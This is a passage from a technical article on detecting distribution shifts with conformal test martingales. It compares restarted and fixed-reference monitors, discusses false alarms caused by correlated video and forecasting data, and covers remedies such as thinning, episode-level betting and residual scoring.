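The median delay hardly changes between T = 500 and T = 2,000, as expected if it depends on ln T. The delay is about twice the 18 observations that the formula gives for these weights, because the bet is not the best one for this shift. With ε = 0.15, the log wealth grows by about 0.28 per observation, compared with 0.72 for the best bet. At a rate of 0.28, the formula gives a delay of about 46 observations, somewhat longer than the simulated delay.

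The slow growth probably also explains the missed early changes. In the first row, the reference set contained only 250 nominal observations, and after a few dozen post-change observations joined it, the p-values were no longer small enough for this bet to increase the martingale.

The comparison favors the restarted monitor because the bet is very bold. A power bet with ε = 0.15 loses 1.05 in log wealth per nominal observation, so the ordinary monitor's wealth is near 10^−455 when the change comes after 1,000 observations. A milder bet would have lost far less. The simulation shows that restarting makes a bold bet usable, but the gain over a well-chosen ordinary monitor would be smaller.

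Anyone reproducing the results should also check the direction of the ranks. The paper's formula gives large p-values to large observations, but the simulated bet increases the martingale when p-values are small. The bet can therefore detect an upward shift only if the ranks are reversed.

A separate simulation for ARL control used a threshold of 10,000 and split the starting capital equally among five power bets, one of which keeps its capital constant. The restarted versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts detected the change faster than the ratio versions, and the gap widened as the change came later. A rough calculation shows why. After 1,000 nominal observations, nearly all the capital in the ordinary mixture is in the constant bet. The next mildest bet, with ε = 0.75, has lost about 38 in log capital and gains 0.35 per observation after the change, so the ratio needs about 130 observations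 to reach 10,000. A fresh mixture has a fifth of its capital in each bet and needs about 18.

On nominal data, both monitors stayed well below the permitted PFA of 10%. Within 2,000 observations, 8 of 1,000 ordinary monitors and 1 of 1,000 restarted ones raised a false alarm. Part of the reason is that the run was short. With weights proportional to k^−1.1, accounts that open after observation 2,000 hold 44% of the starting capital.

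### The cost of computing it

The published algorithm updates every open account at every observation, so the work per observation keeps growing. For the sum, this is unnecessary. Adding up the accounts for each bet first gives one running total per bet:

R_t^θ = f_θ(p_t) · (R_{t−1}^θ + w_t), with R_0^θ = 0 and R_t = Σ_θ π_θ R_t^θ.

With five bets, the sum needs only five stored numbers, however long the stream runs. The richest account can't be tracked this way when there are several bets, because the best starting time for one bet may not be the best for another. The sum is therefore the better default, unless the engineer sets the threshold by simulation.

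The version with the learned score needs much more computation, because the account opened at observation k uses k different bets. As written, the algorithm makes t(t + 1)/2 updates at observation t, which is 2.6 billion at the end of an hour of video. Keeping a running total for each bet reduces this to 72,000, still far more than a handful of fixed bets require.

Shin and colleagues describe a similar growth in memory and computing time for classical rules that estimate the size of the change as they go. The usual solution is to consider only starting times in a recent window, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown in advance. In the fog example, log wealth grows by 0.076 per frame, so over a window of 100 frames it grows by only 7.6 on average, short of the 9.2 needed to reach a threshold of 10,000. Shin and colleagues avoid windows by using mixtures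 in which the number of bets grows slowly with time.

### Earlier ways of limiting the losses

Eliades and Papadopoulos (2022), in *A Betting Function for addressing Concept Drift with Conformal Martingales*, observed that after a long stable period a martingale may be so close to zero that it detects a change late or not at all. Their betting function, Cautious, reduces this decline by not betting while there is no evidence of a change. Eliades and Papadopoulos (2024), in *ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift*, extended Cautious with several density estimators and combined it with an ensemble of martingales.

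The game stays fair only if the decision to sit out depends only on earlier p-values, so the p-values that first arouse suspicion add nothing to the wealth, and false suspicions still reduce it. Suppose such a rule bets on 1% of nominal observations and loses 0.193 in log wealth each time. After 1,000 observations its log wealth is about −2, compared with −193 if it bet on every observation. After a million it is about −1,900. Betting less often reduces the average loss per observation, but the total loss still grows in proportion to time unless false suspicions become rarer as the stream goes on.

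*The power of forgetting in statistical hypothesis testing* (Vovk, 2023) uses "forgetting" to mean discarding some of the data, not discounting a gambler's past losses, so it does not offer another remedy for the delay. The standard way to test a hypothesis that covers many distributions is to test each one and reject the hypothesis only if all the tests reject. Vovk finds that this approach fully covers conformal testing only if it is allowed to discard part of the data. If a monitor discounted its losses instead, for example by raising its wealth to the power 0.99 before each bet, its wealth would grow without a winning bet whenever it was below 1, and Ville's inequality would no longer apply.

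The new method most resembles the sleeping account that Vovk used for binary data in 2021. That account releases 0.1% of its remaining money at each step, which amounts to a restarted sum with weights 0.001 × 0.999^(k−1). For a change after 5,000 observations, as in that simulation, these weights add slightly less delay than the default ones. But because the weights shrink exponentially, the delay eventually grows in proportion to T again. In the Gaussian example with a PFA of 5%, a change after a million observations would take about 1,400 observations to detect, compared with 31 for the default weights.

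## Comparing against a fixed reference set

A conformal p-value is a rank among reference scores, so the engineer has to decide whether to add new scores to the reference set. If every new score is added, the p-values on nominal data are exactly uniform and independent, and the earlier guarantees apply. After a change, however, the changed data also enter the reference set, so new observations gradually come to look normal. A fixed set of nominal scores avoids this dilution, but every p-value then shares that set's sampling errors. A betting strategy that adapts to those errors can make the martingale grow even though nothing has changed.

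### How a growing set absorbs a change

In their 2024 study of conformal CUSUM, Vovk and colleagues simulated 1,000 binary observations that were 1 with probability 0.5, followed by 1,000 that were 1 with probability 0.6. The gambler knew both probabilities and made the best bet for them, which multiplies the wealth by 1.2 if the p-value is at most one half and by 0.8 otherwise. The wealth rose after the change, but then its growth faded, whereas the product of the true likelihood ratios, which needs no reference set, kept rising.

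Just after the change, 60% of the p-values fall in the lower half, and the log wealth grows by 0.020 per observation on average. But each new 1 that joins the reference set makes the next 1 look less unusual, and after about 820 observations the share of p-values in the lower half drops below the 55.0% the gambler needs to break even. By then the log wealth has risen by 6.4 on average, compared with 16.6 for the likelihood ratios, and it falls from there. A CUSUM rule with a threshold of 1,000 needs a rise of 6.9, so whether it ever raises an alarm depends on chance.

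Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, show the same fading with Gaussian scores. They start with 100 reference scores, add 300 nominal observations, and then raise the mean by one standard deviation for 2,000 observations. They rank scores from lowest to highest, so a high score gives a p-value near 1. The p-values average about 0.76 right after the shift. The expected average falls to 0.54 by the end of the stream if the reference set grows, but the p-values stay high if the set is fixed.

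### Why no monitor can detect every change

The fading does not come from a poor choice of score or bet. It is related to the result of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas that, at a fixed changepoint T, a monitor with a PFA of at most α and only the stream to go on has little chance of detecting some changes. A comparison of two streams explains why:

1. Let the new distribution P_1 equal the nominal distribution P_0 except that, with a small probability ε, an observation comes from somewhere else.
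2. Compare a stream that switches from P_0 to P_1 after T observations with one that follows P_1 from the start. The two differ only in their first T observations, and one can generate them so that they coincide completely with probability at least 1 − Tε.
3. The stream that follows P_1 throughout contains no change, so the monitor raises an alarm on it with probability at most α.
4. The monitor therefore raises an alarm on the stream with the change with probability at most α + Tε.

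If the change affects one observation in 100,000 and comes after 1,000 observations, a monitor with a 5% probability of false alarm (PFA) detects it with probability at most 6%.

Large changes are easier to detect, but the evidence for them is limited too. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that an e-process valid under every unchanged distribution almost surely stays bounded after the change, provided P_1 can produce everything that P_0 can. The fading in the binary simulation is an example. Vovk and colleagues call such decay inevitable in a test of exchangeability and do not regard it as a sign of inefficiency.

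With clean reference data, the monitor tests a narrower hypothesis: that the observations share the distribution of the reference data, rather than just some common distribution. A stream that follows P_1 from its first observation now counts as changed, so step 3 fails if the engineer knows the nominal distribution exactly. With only n clean observations, a weaker form of the argument still holds, with T + n in place of T, so some changes are still too small to detect. But for changes that clearly exceed the sampling error of the reference set, the evidence can now grow without limit.

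Starting a growing reference set with clean data only slows the dilution, because the post-change data eventually outnumber the rest.

### How a fixed set produces false alarms

Suppose a monitor ranks every new score against the same 1,000 nominal scores and bets as if the p-values were independent and uniform. By chance, the reference scores may be slightly too low, so new nominal observations rank slightly too high. Given the reference set, the average rank of a nominal observation typically differs from one half by 1/√(12n), which is 0.009 for n = 1,000.

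This error is the same at every step, so a gambler can learn it. If the average rank is 0.509, a small constant bet on high ranks increases the log wealth by about 0.0005 per observation. The wealth reaches 20 after about 6,000 nominal observations, or five minutes of video at 20 frames a second. With 100 reference scores, the wealth reaches 20 in about 30 seconds. Larger reference sets only postpone the false alarm, because the error is almost never zero and the stream has no end.

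Shaer and colleagues simulated 100 runs for each size of reference set and found that this naive monitor exceeded its 5% false-alarm level even with large sets, and by more with small ones. Adding 1 to the counts or breaking ties at random does not solve this problem, because it is separate from the problem of p-values that are exactly zero.

### A bet that pays for the uncertainty

The conditional conformal test martingale of Shaer and colleagues keeps the fixed set and charges the gambler for its possible error. "Conditional" means that the guarantee holds given the particular reference set, as long as that set is reasonably representative. The method works as follows:

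1. Compute p̂, the share of the n reference scores that are at most as large as the new score. Ranks run from below, so unusually high scores give values near 1.
2. Choose a confidence level 1 − δ and compute the band width ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ the true distribution function lies within ε of the reference set's distribution function at every point.
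3. Before the next score arrives, choose a stake η between −1 and 1. A positive stake bets on high ranks and a negative one on low ranks.
4. Multiply the wealth by b = 1 + κ[η(p̂ − 0.5) − |η|ε], where κ = 1/(0.5 + ε) keeps the factor between 0 and 2.
5. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

The penalty |η|ε prevents the gambler from profiting from errors in the estimated ranks. Ranks computed from the true distribution function would average exactly 0.5 on nominal data. If the true function lies inside the band, each p̂ is within ε of the true rank, so the average of p̂ lies between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε. The gambler can therefore gain at most κ|η|ε per step from the error, and the penalty subtracts exactly that amount.

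With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, ε = √(ln 40/2,000) = 0.043 and κ = 1.84. A stake of 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 1.33 if p̂ is 0.9, by 0.96 if it is 0.5, and by 0.59 if it is 0.1. The gambler breaks even at a rank of 0.543 instead of 0.5.

### Which changes become undetectable

A constant stake can gain wealth in the long run only if the average rank after the change lies outside the interval from 0.457 to 0.543. Several real faults could stay inside it:

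- If a Gaussian score's mean rises by 0.15 standard deviations or less, the average rank stays below 0.543. This assumes a reference set that matches the nominal distribution. With typical sampling error the limit lies between 0.12 and 0.19.
- If a loose cable ruins one image in twelve and leaves the others unchanged, the average rank is 11/12 × 0.5 + 1/12 × 1 = 0.542. The monitor ignores this fault even though the ruined images get the highest possible rank. A gambler who knew to bet on the top hundredth of the ranks would need about 24 images to reach 20.
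- If a sensor's noise doubles while its mean stays the same, the average rank stays at 0.5, so a straight-line bet misses the change however large the reference set is. The absolute value of the reading is a better score here, because it raises the average rank to 0.70.

Adding reference data narrows the band, but its width shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The table shows the limits for a 95% confidence band, again for a reference set that matches the nominal distribution.

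| Reference scores | Band width ε | Gaussian mean shift needed (standard deviations) | Share of observations that must move to the top rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.49 | 27% |
| 500 | 0.061 | 0.22 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.15 | 8.6% |
| 4,000 | 0.021 | 0.08 | 4.3% |

For this bet, the band is wider than necessary. It serves only to limit the average rank in the argument for fairness, and for a continuous score that average has a known distribution with standard deviation 1/√(12n). With 1,000 reference scores, the average lies within 0.018 of one half 95% of the time. A penalty of 0.018 would therefore give the same guarantee and lower the smallest detectable mean shift from 0.15 to about 0.06 standard deviations. Bets of other shapes need a band for the whole distribution, and Shaer and colleagues leave those bets to future work.

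### The total false-alarm probability

The monitor can raise a false alarm in two ways. With probability at most δ the reference set is unrepresentative, and in the worst case a false alarm is then certain. Otherwise Ville's inequality limits the probability to α. The total is at most

α + (1 − α)δ.

With α and δ both at 5%, the bound is 9.75%. To lower it to 5%, an engineer can set both to about 2.5%. The wealth threshold then rises from 20 to about 40, and the band for 1,000 scores widens only from 0.043 to 0.047.

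Each run of the monitor carries a new risk of α, but the engineers take the risk of δ only once, when they collect the reference data. If a thousand cars share a bad reference set, false alarms may occur across the whole fleet.

In return, a fixed reference set lets the bets depend on more information. With a growing set, they may depend only on earlier p-values. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove that with a fixed set, the guarantee also holds for bets that depend on all the earlier scores. Given the reference set, each nominal score is independent of the ones before it, so seeing the earlier scores gives the gambler no advantage. The proof needs this independence, and exchangeability alone would not be enough.

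A fixed set also makes a finite average delay possible under a PFA guarantee. Let Δ be the distance of the average post-change rank from one half, minus the average band width. Shaer and colleagues prove that if Δ is positive and the shift is present from the first observation, the monitor detects it with probability 1, with an average delay of order ln(1/(αΔ))/Δ² observations. With no clean data, a PFA guarantee makes the average delay infinite for many pairs of distributions, but here the reference set already defines what counts as nominal. An unlucky reference set could still hide the change, so the theorem takes the set as given and requires Δ to be positive for that set.

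### Choosing the stake as an investment

Shaer and colleagues adjust the stake after every observation with the online Newton step, a learning rule that moves the stake towards values that would have increased wealth more. The rule keeps the stake between −0.5 and 0.5. On nominal data the stake fluctuates around zero and the penalty reduces wealth, so they set the stake to zero whenever its absolute value is below 0.1. This preserves wealth before the change but slows the first reaction after it.

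Liu and colleagues replace the learning rule with a portfolio of three assets:

- Cash always keeps its value.
- The up asset pays what a stake of 1 would pay.
- The down asset pays what a stake of −1 would pay.

With 1,000 reference scores and a rank of 0.9, cash, the up asset and the down asset multiply the money invested in them by 1, 1.66 and 0.18. Putting half the wealth in cash and half in the up asset multiplies it by 1.33, the same as a stake of 0.5. Any stake η corresponds to putting a fraction |η| of the wealth into one risky asset and the rest into cash. The penalty term |η|ε, which has a kink at zero, becomes part of the asset returns, so methods from portfolio theory apply directly.

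One such method, Thomas Cover's universal portfolio of 1991, spreads the money over all possible fixed splits between the assets and lets each split run by itself. It has no settings to tune, and after r rounds it holds at least 1/(2r + 1) of what the best split would have earned.

Like the restarted monitor of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, this one opens a new account before every observation, in this case a universal portfolio. The portfolio that starts at observation s receives the share

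π_s = ln 2 · (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2))

of the initial wealth. These shares sum to 1, as a PFA guarantee requires, and shrink at nearly the same rate as the default weights of the earlier monitor.

The combined portfolio may hold both risky assets at once, and would then incur the penalty on both. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using the portfolio only to choose the stake. They subtract the share in the down asset from the share in the up asset and place the difference as a single bet. The resulting wealth is never lower than the portfolio's. The engineer has to choose only α and δ.

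Suppose the mean shifts by one standard deviation after 4,000 nominal observations. To raise an alarm, the log wealth must grow by 3.0 to reach a threshold of 20, by another 12.9 to make up for the small starting share, and by about 5 more to offset what is lost while learning the right split. The best fixed stake adds roughly 0.25 per observation, so the alarm should come within about 80 observations. The formal bound on the average delay is far looser, at around 16,000 observations for the same case, and is useful mainly because it shows that the delay grows with the logarithm of the changepoint.

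Computation is the main obstacle to using the method on video. A direct implementation takes time proportional to T³ for T observations. Liu and colleagues reduce this to T² ln T with fast Fourier transforms, which made the calculation 5.7 times faster at 12,000 observations, or only ten minutes of camera frames. Memory use also grows with T². A handful of fixed stakes with one running total each would need much less time and memory and would keep the false-alarm guarantee, though not the proven delay.

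### What the experiments found

Shaer and colleagues compared their conditional monitor with a standard one whose reference set grows. Both used the same learning rule and began with the same 1,000 scores from N(0,1). They set α to 5% and used a 90% confidence band, so the total false-alarm bound was 14.5%. Depending on the design, the mean shifted immediately by various amounts, shifted by two standard deviations after 200, 400 or 600 observations, or drifted steadily upwards. In 100 runs of each design, the conditional monitor detected the change sooner and more often than the standard one.

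Another experiment used ImageNet-C, a set of ordinary photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The score was the entropy of a fixed image classifier's class probabilities, and every image in the stream had the most severe level of corruption. The conditional monitor was faster than the standard monitor with at least 500 reference images, but with only 100, the band was too wide. On the digital corruptions, which shift the entropy least, it missed 9 of 150 changes in streams of 37,500 images, while the standard monitor missed 4.

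Liu and colleagues extended both tests with much longer nominal periods. The Gaussian test had up to 4,000 nominal observations before either a gradual drift or a mean shift of 1, 1.5 or 2 standard deviations, with 100 runs per setting. The image test had up to 8,000 clean photographs before the corrupted ones, with 150 runs per setting (10 random seeds for each of 15 corruptions). The threshold was 20 in every run.

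For a shift of one standard deviation, the median delay of the conditional monitor with the old learning rule rose from 24 observations for an immediate change to 216 for a change after 4,000. The restarting portfolio slowed down far less. Across the sharp Gaussian shifts and drifts, its delay grew by only 2.2 to 3.8 observations each time the changepoint moved later by a factor of e, or 2.7. These results compare the two on late changes:

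| Test | Restarting portfolio | Conditional monitor with the learning rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian shift of 1 after 4,000: observations needed to detect 90% of changes | 72 | 245 |
| Corrupted images after 8,000 clean ones, 1,000 reference images: median delay | 51 | 245 |
| Corrupted images after 8,000 clean ones: changes detected within 100 images | 82% | 0% |

In the Gaussian test, all the methods detected immediate changes about equally fast. On images with 1,000 reference scores, the older monitors were faster only when the change came after 125 images. They place no bets during an initial warm-up period, so they had lost little wealth by then.

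False-alarm rates stayed below 5%, except that the standard monitor reached 10% on images with 4,000 reference scores, even though its guarantee is exact for exchangeable data. If the 15 corruptions shared the same clean images for each seed, a false alarm by chance on one of the ten streams would account for the 10%.

### Which error costs more

Both monitors in the table use a fixed reference set, so their difference comes from how they bet. It is less clear whether the fixed set itself speeds up detection. With 1,000 reference scores and a shift of one standard deviation, the average rank rises to 0.76, 0.26 above one half. The penalty reduces this excess by 0.043 from the first observation onwards. With a growing set, dilution reduces it by 0.26 · r/(1,000 + r) after r post-change observations, which reaches 0.043 only when r is about 200. If 4,000 nominal observations have joined the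 growing set before the change, r must be almost 1,000 for the same reduction.

Most alarms in these experiments came sooner than that, so the growing set should have been faster if the bets were equally good. But Shaer and colleagues found an advantage for the fixed set even when the shift was immediate. The scale factor κ may explain this. If the learning rule held both monitors to the same range of stakes, the conditional monitor could bet nearly twice as aggressively. Liu and colleagues found hardly any difference for immediate shifts.

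The fixed set has a clearer advantage when a monitor needs hundreds of post-change observations to reach its threshold, as happens when it must first recover earlier losses. Restarting removes most of the need for so many observations. Liu and colleagues did not test a restarted monitor with a growing set, so their results do not separate the benefit of the fixed set from that of the restarts.

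## Handling correlated observations

Exchangeability requires every pair of observations to have the same joint distribution. Video fails this requirement even when nothing is wrong, because two frames taken 50 milliseconds apart look almost the same, while two frames taken an hour apart may show different roads. Sensor readings, such as the temperature of a motor that takes minutes to warm up, also fail it, as do robot states, since an arm's position at one step largely determines its position at the next. The order of the frames carries information even if the distribution of a single frame stays the same and there is no changepoint.

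This makes the gambler's game unfair. If two p-values are each uniform but related to each other, each payoff still averages 1, but the average of their product is

E[f(p_1) · f(p_2)] = 1 + Cov(f(p_1), f(p_2)).

When high payoffs tend to follow high payoffs, their covariance is positive, so the average wealth after two nominal frames is above 1 and Ville's inequality no longer applies. Checking the p-values individually does not reveal this problem, because their histogram can still be flat.

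### One scene counted ten times

Suppose a car drives under a bridge, and for half a second the shadow makes ten frames look slightly unusual. Each frame gets a p-value of 0.05, so the bet 0.5/√p multiplies the wealth by √5 ≈ 2.24 each time. The ten frames together multiply it by 5^5 = 3,125. Wealth that starts at 1 passes 20 on the fourth frame.

The ten frames all show the same shadow, and one scene in 20 is at least this unusual. If the frames were independent, ten p-values of 0.05 or less would occur only about once in 10^13 attempts. The shadow justifies multiplying the martingale by about 2.24 once, but the monitor does so for every frame, which multiplies it by 3,125 in total.

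If the whole drive consisted of independent half-second scenes, about six scenes a minute would be this unusual, and a CUSUM rule with a threshold of 3,000 would raise a false alarm roughly every ten seconds. When the frames are exchangeable, the same rule guarantees an average of at least 3,000 frames, or 150 seconds, before a false alarm.

A milder bet does not help much. The two-level bet pays 1.5 for any p-value below one half, so half of all scenes would multiply the wealth by 1.5^10 ≈ 58. The average wealth after one nominal scene would be about 29 instead of 1.

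### A monitor on five forecasting streams

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) measures how a conformal test martingale behaves on real correlated data. The data are two records of oil temperature in electrical transformers and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. Three pretrained forecasting models predict the next 96 values at every step, and a small adapter corrects the forecasts as the true values arrive. The monitor uses the adapter's squared error over all 96 values as its score, ranks it among the last 250 scores, and averages 19 power bets. When the martingale's wealth reaches 20, the monitor raises an alarm and resets the wealth to 1.

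On synthetic streams of independent scores, at most 1 of 60 runs raised an alarm, even over 52,117 steps. On the real streams, all 135 runs raised alarms, between 18 and 1,340 each. If the data were exchangeable, Ville's inequality implies that at most about 7 of these runs would be expected to raise any alarm. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts rules computed from the same p-values did no better. With a threshold of 10,000, Shiryaev–Roberts raised a median of 320 alarms per run, compared with an expected 1.3 to 5.2 on exchangeable data.

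The 135 runs provide less evidence than 135 independent runs would, because they reuse five recordings and differ only in the forecasting model, the monitor variant and the random numbers. The recordings may also contain real changes, so some of the alarms could be justified.

In a follow-up, *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. One source of correlation is the way the score is computed. Each score sums squared errors over 96 values, and the next score covers 95 of them. If the individual errors are independent and each score sums m of them, the correlation between scores k steps apart is (m − k)/m for k up to m. For neighbouring scores this is 95/96, or about 0.99. Scores 96 steps apart share no values, so they are independent. Exchangeability would require every pair of scores to have the same joint distribution, so these scores are not exchangeable.

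Han and colleagues isolated this effect by simulating forecasts with purely random errors and a scorer that knew the true error distribution. When every score used fresh errors, 2 or 3 of 60 runs reached a wealth of 20, depending on the random numbers that broke ties. That rose to 58 or 59 runs when the scores overlapped as they do in practice.

Overlap does not explain all the alarms on the real streams. The errors of the forecasting models alone, without an adapter, set off an alarm in all 45 runs. To see how much the order of the errors mattered, the researchers shuffled them within blocks and reran the adapter and the monitor. They counted the runs out of 45 in which the wealth reached 20, both when the true values arrived at once and when they arrived 96 steps late. The bound is 2.25 runs.

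| Order of the errors | True values at once | 96 steps late |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 45 |
| Shuffled within blocks of 192 | 24 | 27 |
| Shuffled within blocks of 2,048 | 9 | 10 |
| Shuffled over the whole run | 5 | 8 |

Shuffling within blocks of 2,048 preserves slow changes from one block to the next, yet it removed most of the alarms. Short-range correlation therefore probably caused more of the alarms than real changes did.

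Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. A textbook version of the monitor, with a growing reference set and no restarts, still crossed a threshold of 1 million in all 90 runs and a threshold of 100 million in 80 of them.

### Checks on nominal recordings

Engineers can check for harmful correlation before deployment in the nominal recordings they held back.

A histogram of the p-values should be flat. In an hour of video at 20 frames a second, each of ten equal bins should hold 7,200 p-values, with a typical deviation of about 80. If every scene produces ten identical p-values, the typical deviation grows to about 250, so a moderately uneven histogram may only mean that the recording contains few scenes. A tall bin that recurs in several recordings points to a poor reference set or a faulty score.

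The autocorrelation shows what the histogram cannot. At lag k it is

r_k = Σ (p_t − p̄)(p_{t+k} − p̄) / Σ (p_t − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the average p-value. For independent p-values it should stay within about ±2/√n, which is ±0.0075 for an hour of video. The lag at which it dies out is a first estimate of how far apart observations must be to count separately. Among 8,640 p-value streams that Han and colleagues built from errors at a single forecast distance, a test for autocorrelation rejected independence in every one, while a test for uniformity found nothing wrong with 1,084.

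Computing the autocorrelation from the p-values is safer than computing it from the raw scores. In the weather stream, one very large error dominated the calculation and made the adapter's errors look uncorrelated, in runs where Han and Qu counted between 115 and 277 alarms. Checking the logarithms of the payoffs also helps, because p-values can have no linear correlation and still alternate between periods of moderate and extreme values.

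Some detectable correlation is harmless. In one simulated setting, the autocorrelation test detected correlation in 58 of 60 runs, but the monitor raised an alarm in only 2. The next check therefore replays the recordings through the complete monitor, once in their original order and many times in shuffled order. If the wealth grows in both cases, the p-values or the bets are faulty; for example, a p-value may be able to equal exactly zero. If the wealth grows only in the original order, the recording contains correlation or a real change, and shuffling within blocks helps to distinguish the two.

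A replay can also reveal that a score is still adapting. In a simulation with no change in the data, the full adaptive system raised alarms in all 60 runs. Han and colleagues traced this to the adapter's noise estimate, which was still settling. The average score rose from 90.2 to 96.1, so each new score exceeded most of the earlier ones. After a longer warm-up, the system raised no alarms in any run.

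The last check compares alarms per hour with the guaranteed rate. Directly confirming a rate of one false alarm per 100 hours with 95% confidence takes about 300 hours of recordings without an alarm. Testing the same assumption at a lower threshold takes less data. With a CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of 72,000, ten hours of exchangeable frames should produce at most ten alarms on average. If the replay produces 200 alarms, the guarantee at higher thresholds should not be trusted either.

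### Thinning the stream

The simplest remedy is to keep only every kth observation, with k large enough for the correlation to die out. Han and colleagues prove that keeping every 96th score in the overlapping-score simulation restores the guarantee for the scorer that is given the truth. On the real streams, they thinned the saved scores and counted how often the wealth still reached 20. They also tested the same number of consecutive scores, to check that the improvement did not come just from having fewer scores.

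| Scores kept | Share reaching 20, thinned | Share reaching 20, same number of consecutive scores |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Every 8th | 49% | 100% |
| Every 16th | 23% | 83% |
| Every 32nd | 19% | 72% |
| Every 96th | 3% | 63% |

The 3% is an average over the streams, and the figure for weather alone is 13%. Electricity use also has a weekly cycle longer than the 96 steps, so the spacing must be based on the measured correlation, not just the overlap.

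The effect was smaller in live use. When the monitor received only every 96th score, the number of runs with an alarm fell from 45 of 45 to 11 or 10, depending on how soon the true values arrived. But the monitor also had only 1/96 as many chances to raise an alarm, and the number of alarms per score fell by only 42% or 17%.

Thinning the observations slows detection. If a car's scenes stay similar for five seconds, the monitor may use one frame in 100, and a change that takes nine independent observations to detect takes 45 seconds. The loss is smaller than it seems, because the discarded frames would have repeated much of the same evidence. After Han and colleagues added a lasting change to the streams, the thinned monitor raised an alarm in 43 of 45 runs, compared with 8 of 45 without the change. The median delays were 405 and 501 steps, or four to five scores.

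Some driving monitors use a sliding window, which limits how long an odd scene can influence the wealth but does not make the frames in the window independent.

### One observation per episode

Many systems repeat the same task, such as taxiing to a runway or docking at a station. The whole episode can then serve as one observation. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, argue that several unusual frames from one episode may be no more evidence of a change than a single one. Their monitor takes one sample from each episode and bets on whether a neural network can tell new episodes from old ones:

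1. Set aside some of the earlier samples, and train a network on pairs of the others to recognise which sample in a pair is more recent.
2. After a new episode, pair its sample with one that was set aside, and let the network guess which is newer.
3. Multiply the wealth by 2e/(1 + e) ≈ 1.46 if the guess is right and by 2/(1 + e) ≈ 0.54 if it is wrong.
4. Add the new sample to the recent ones and train the network a little further.

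If nothing has changed, the two samples in a pair are interchangeable, so any network guesses correctly half the time and the payoffs average 1. The probability of a correct guess must stay at one half given all earlier guesses, which holds if each set-aside sample is used only once. If a sample that happened to look old were reused, the network would keep guessing correctly even without a change.

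With a threshold of 100, an alarm requires at least 13 correct guesses. Luo and colleagues tested the monitor on camera images from simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway as day turns to night. Each episode had about 30 images, and the monitor used one of them. Over 100 trials, it raised an alarm after 14.45 episodes on average and never missed the change. A conformal martingale with a nearest-neighbour score needed 161.18 episodes and missed the change in 34 trials. The same martingale on features from a pretrained network needed 37.44 episodes and missed the change in one trial. Both martingales also used one image per episode, so the gain came from the learned guess, not the choice of unit. In 300 trials without a change, the new monitor raised two false alarms, which is consistent with the guaranteed false-alarm rate of 1%.

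They also tested a robot that floats almost without friction over a granite table and uses a camera to steer towards a docking target. They ran 30 normal episodes, then began sticking one more white strip on the target after each episode. The monitor raised an alarm at episode 21 of this second phase, and the robot first failed at episode 30. Neither conformal martingale had raised an alarm by then. This was a single sequence of episodes, so it is weak evidence of how far ahead of a failure the monitor usually raises an alarm.

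A monitor of this kind cannot stop a robot mid-episode, and a sudden fault may cause an accident before 13 episodes finish. A fleet shortens the wait because every robot contributes episodes. Episodes can also be correlated; for example, ten flights on one foggy morning resemble each other more than ten flights spread over a year. Monitors for robot manipulation can react within an episode by calibrating a threshold on whole rollouts, which already contain the usual correlation between steps.

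### Scoring the residuals of a dynamics model

Much of the correlation between successive robot states comes from predictable dynamics. If a model predicts the next state from the current state and the control command, the monitor can score the prediction error, or residual. With a perfect model and independent disturbances, the residuals are independent.

Monitoring residuals improves validity but makes detection appear slower. Suppose a sensor reading follows x_{t+1} = 0.95x_t + w_t, where the disturbances w_t are independent Gaussians, and the mean of x then shifts by one of its standard deviations. Treating the readings as independent gives an expected gain of 0.5 in log wealth per observation, so wealth would pass 100 after about nine observations. The residuals shift by only 0.16 of their own standard deviation, apart from one large value if the jump is sudden. Their log wealth can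 grow by only 0.013 per observation, so detection takes about 360 observations. The faster rate is illusory because neighbouring readings contain mostly the same information. A change in the dynamics, such as worn brakes, can show up in the residuals immediately.

Real models leave some correlation in their errors. For the forecasting streams, Han and colleagues found that one-step-ahead errors had lag-one autocorrelations between −0.13 and 0.31, compared with a typical 0.72 to 0.98 across all forecast horizons. The one-step errors still set off an alarm in all 45 runs. Dividing them by the typical error over the last 250 steps reduced this to 12 of 45, probably because errors of similar size cluster in time even when their signs are unrelated. However, this division also makes a lasting increase in the errors look normal once it fills the 250 steps.

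The dynamics model should also stay fixed, because an adapter that keeps learning adjusts to the change, which then no longer shows in its errors. An e-detector with a threshold of 400 raised an alarm within 960 steps of an added change in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the frozen models' errors, and in none when it monitored the adapter's errors.

### Testing a condition that allows dependence

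Another approach is to replace exchangeability with a condition that correlated data can satisfy. Engineers sometimes prove that a controlled system is safe, or that it reaches its goal, with a supermartingale certificate, a function of the state whose average next value must not exceed a stated bound. The proof relies on a model that may not match the real system. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tests the condition on a single run of the real system.

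One of their examples is a robot that moves 0.01 towards its target with probability 3/4 and slips back by 0.01 with probability 1/4. The certificate is the distance to the target, which must fall by at least 0.005 per step on average. Consecutive positions are almost identical, so a test of exchangeability would soon raise an alarm. The new monitor looks at how much each change exceeds the permitted average:

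W = (change in the certificate − permitted change) / B,

where B is large enough to keep W at or above −1, and is known before the step. With B = 0.02, a slip gives W = 3/4 and a forward step gives −1/4, which average 0 at the assumed slip rate. The gambler chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λW. If the average next W is at most 0 given everything seen so far, the bet cannot make money on average, however strongly the states depend on one another. Suppose a steep slope raises the slip probability to one half. With a stake of 0.5, the log wealth then grows by about 0.09 per step and reaches a threshold of 20 after some 32 steps.

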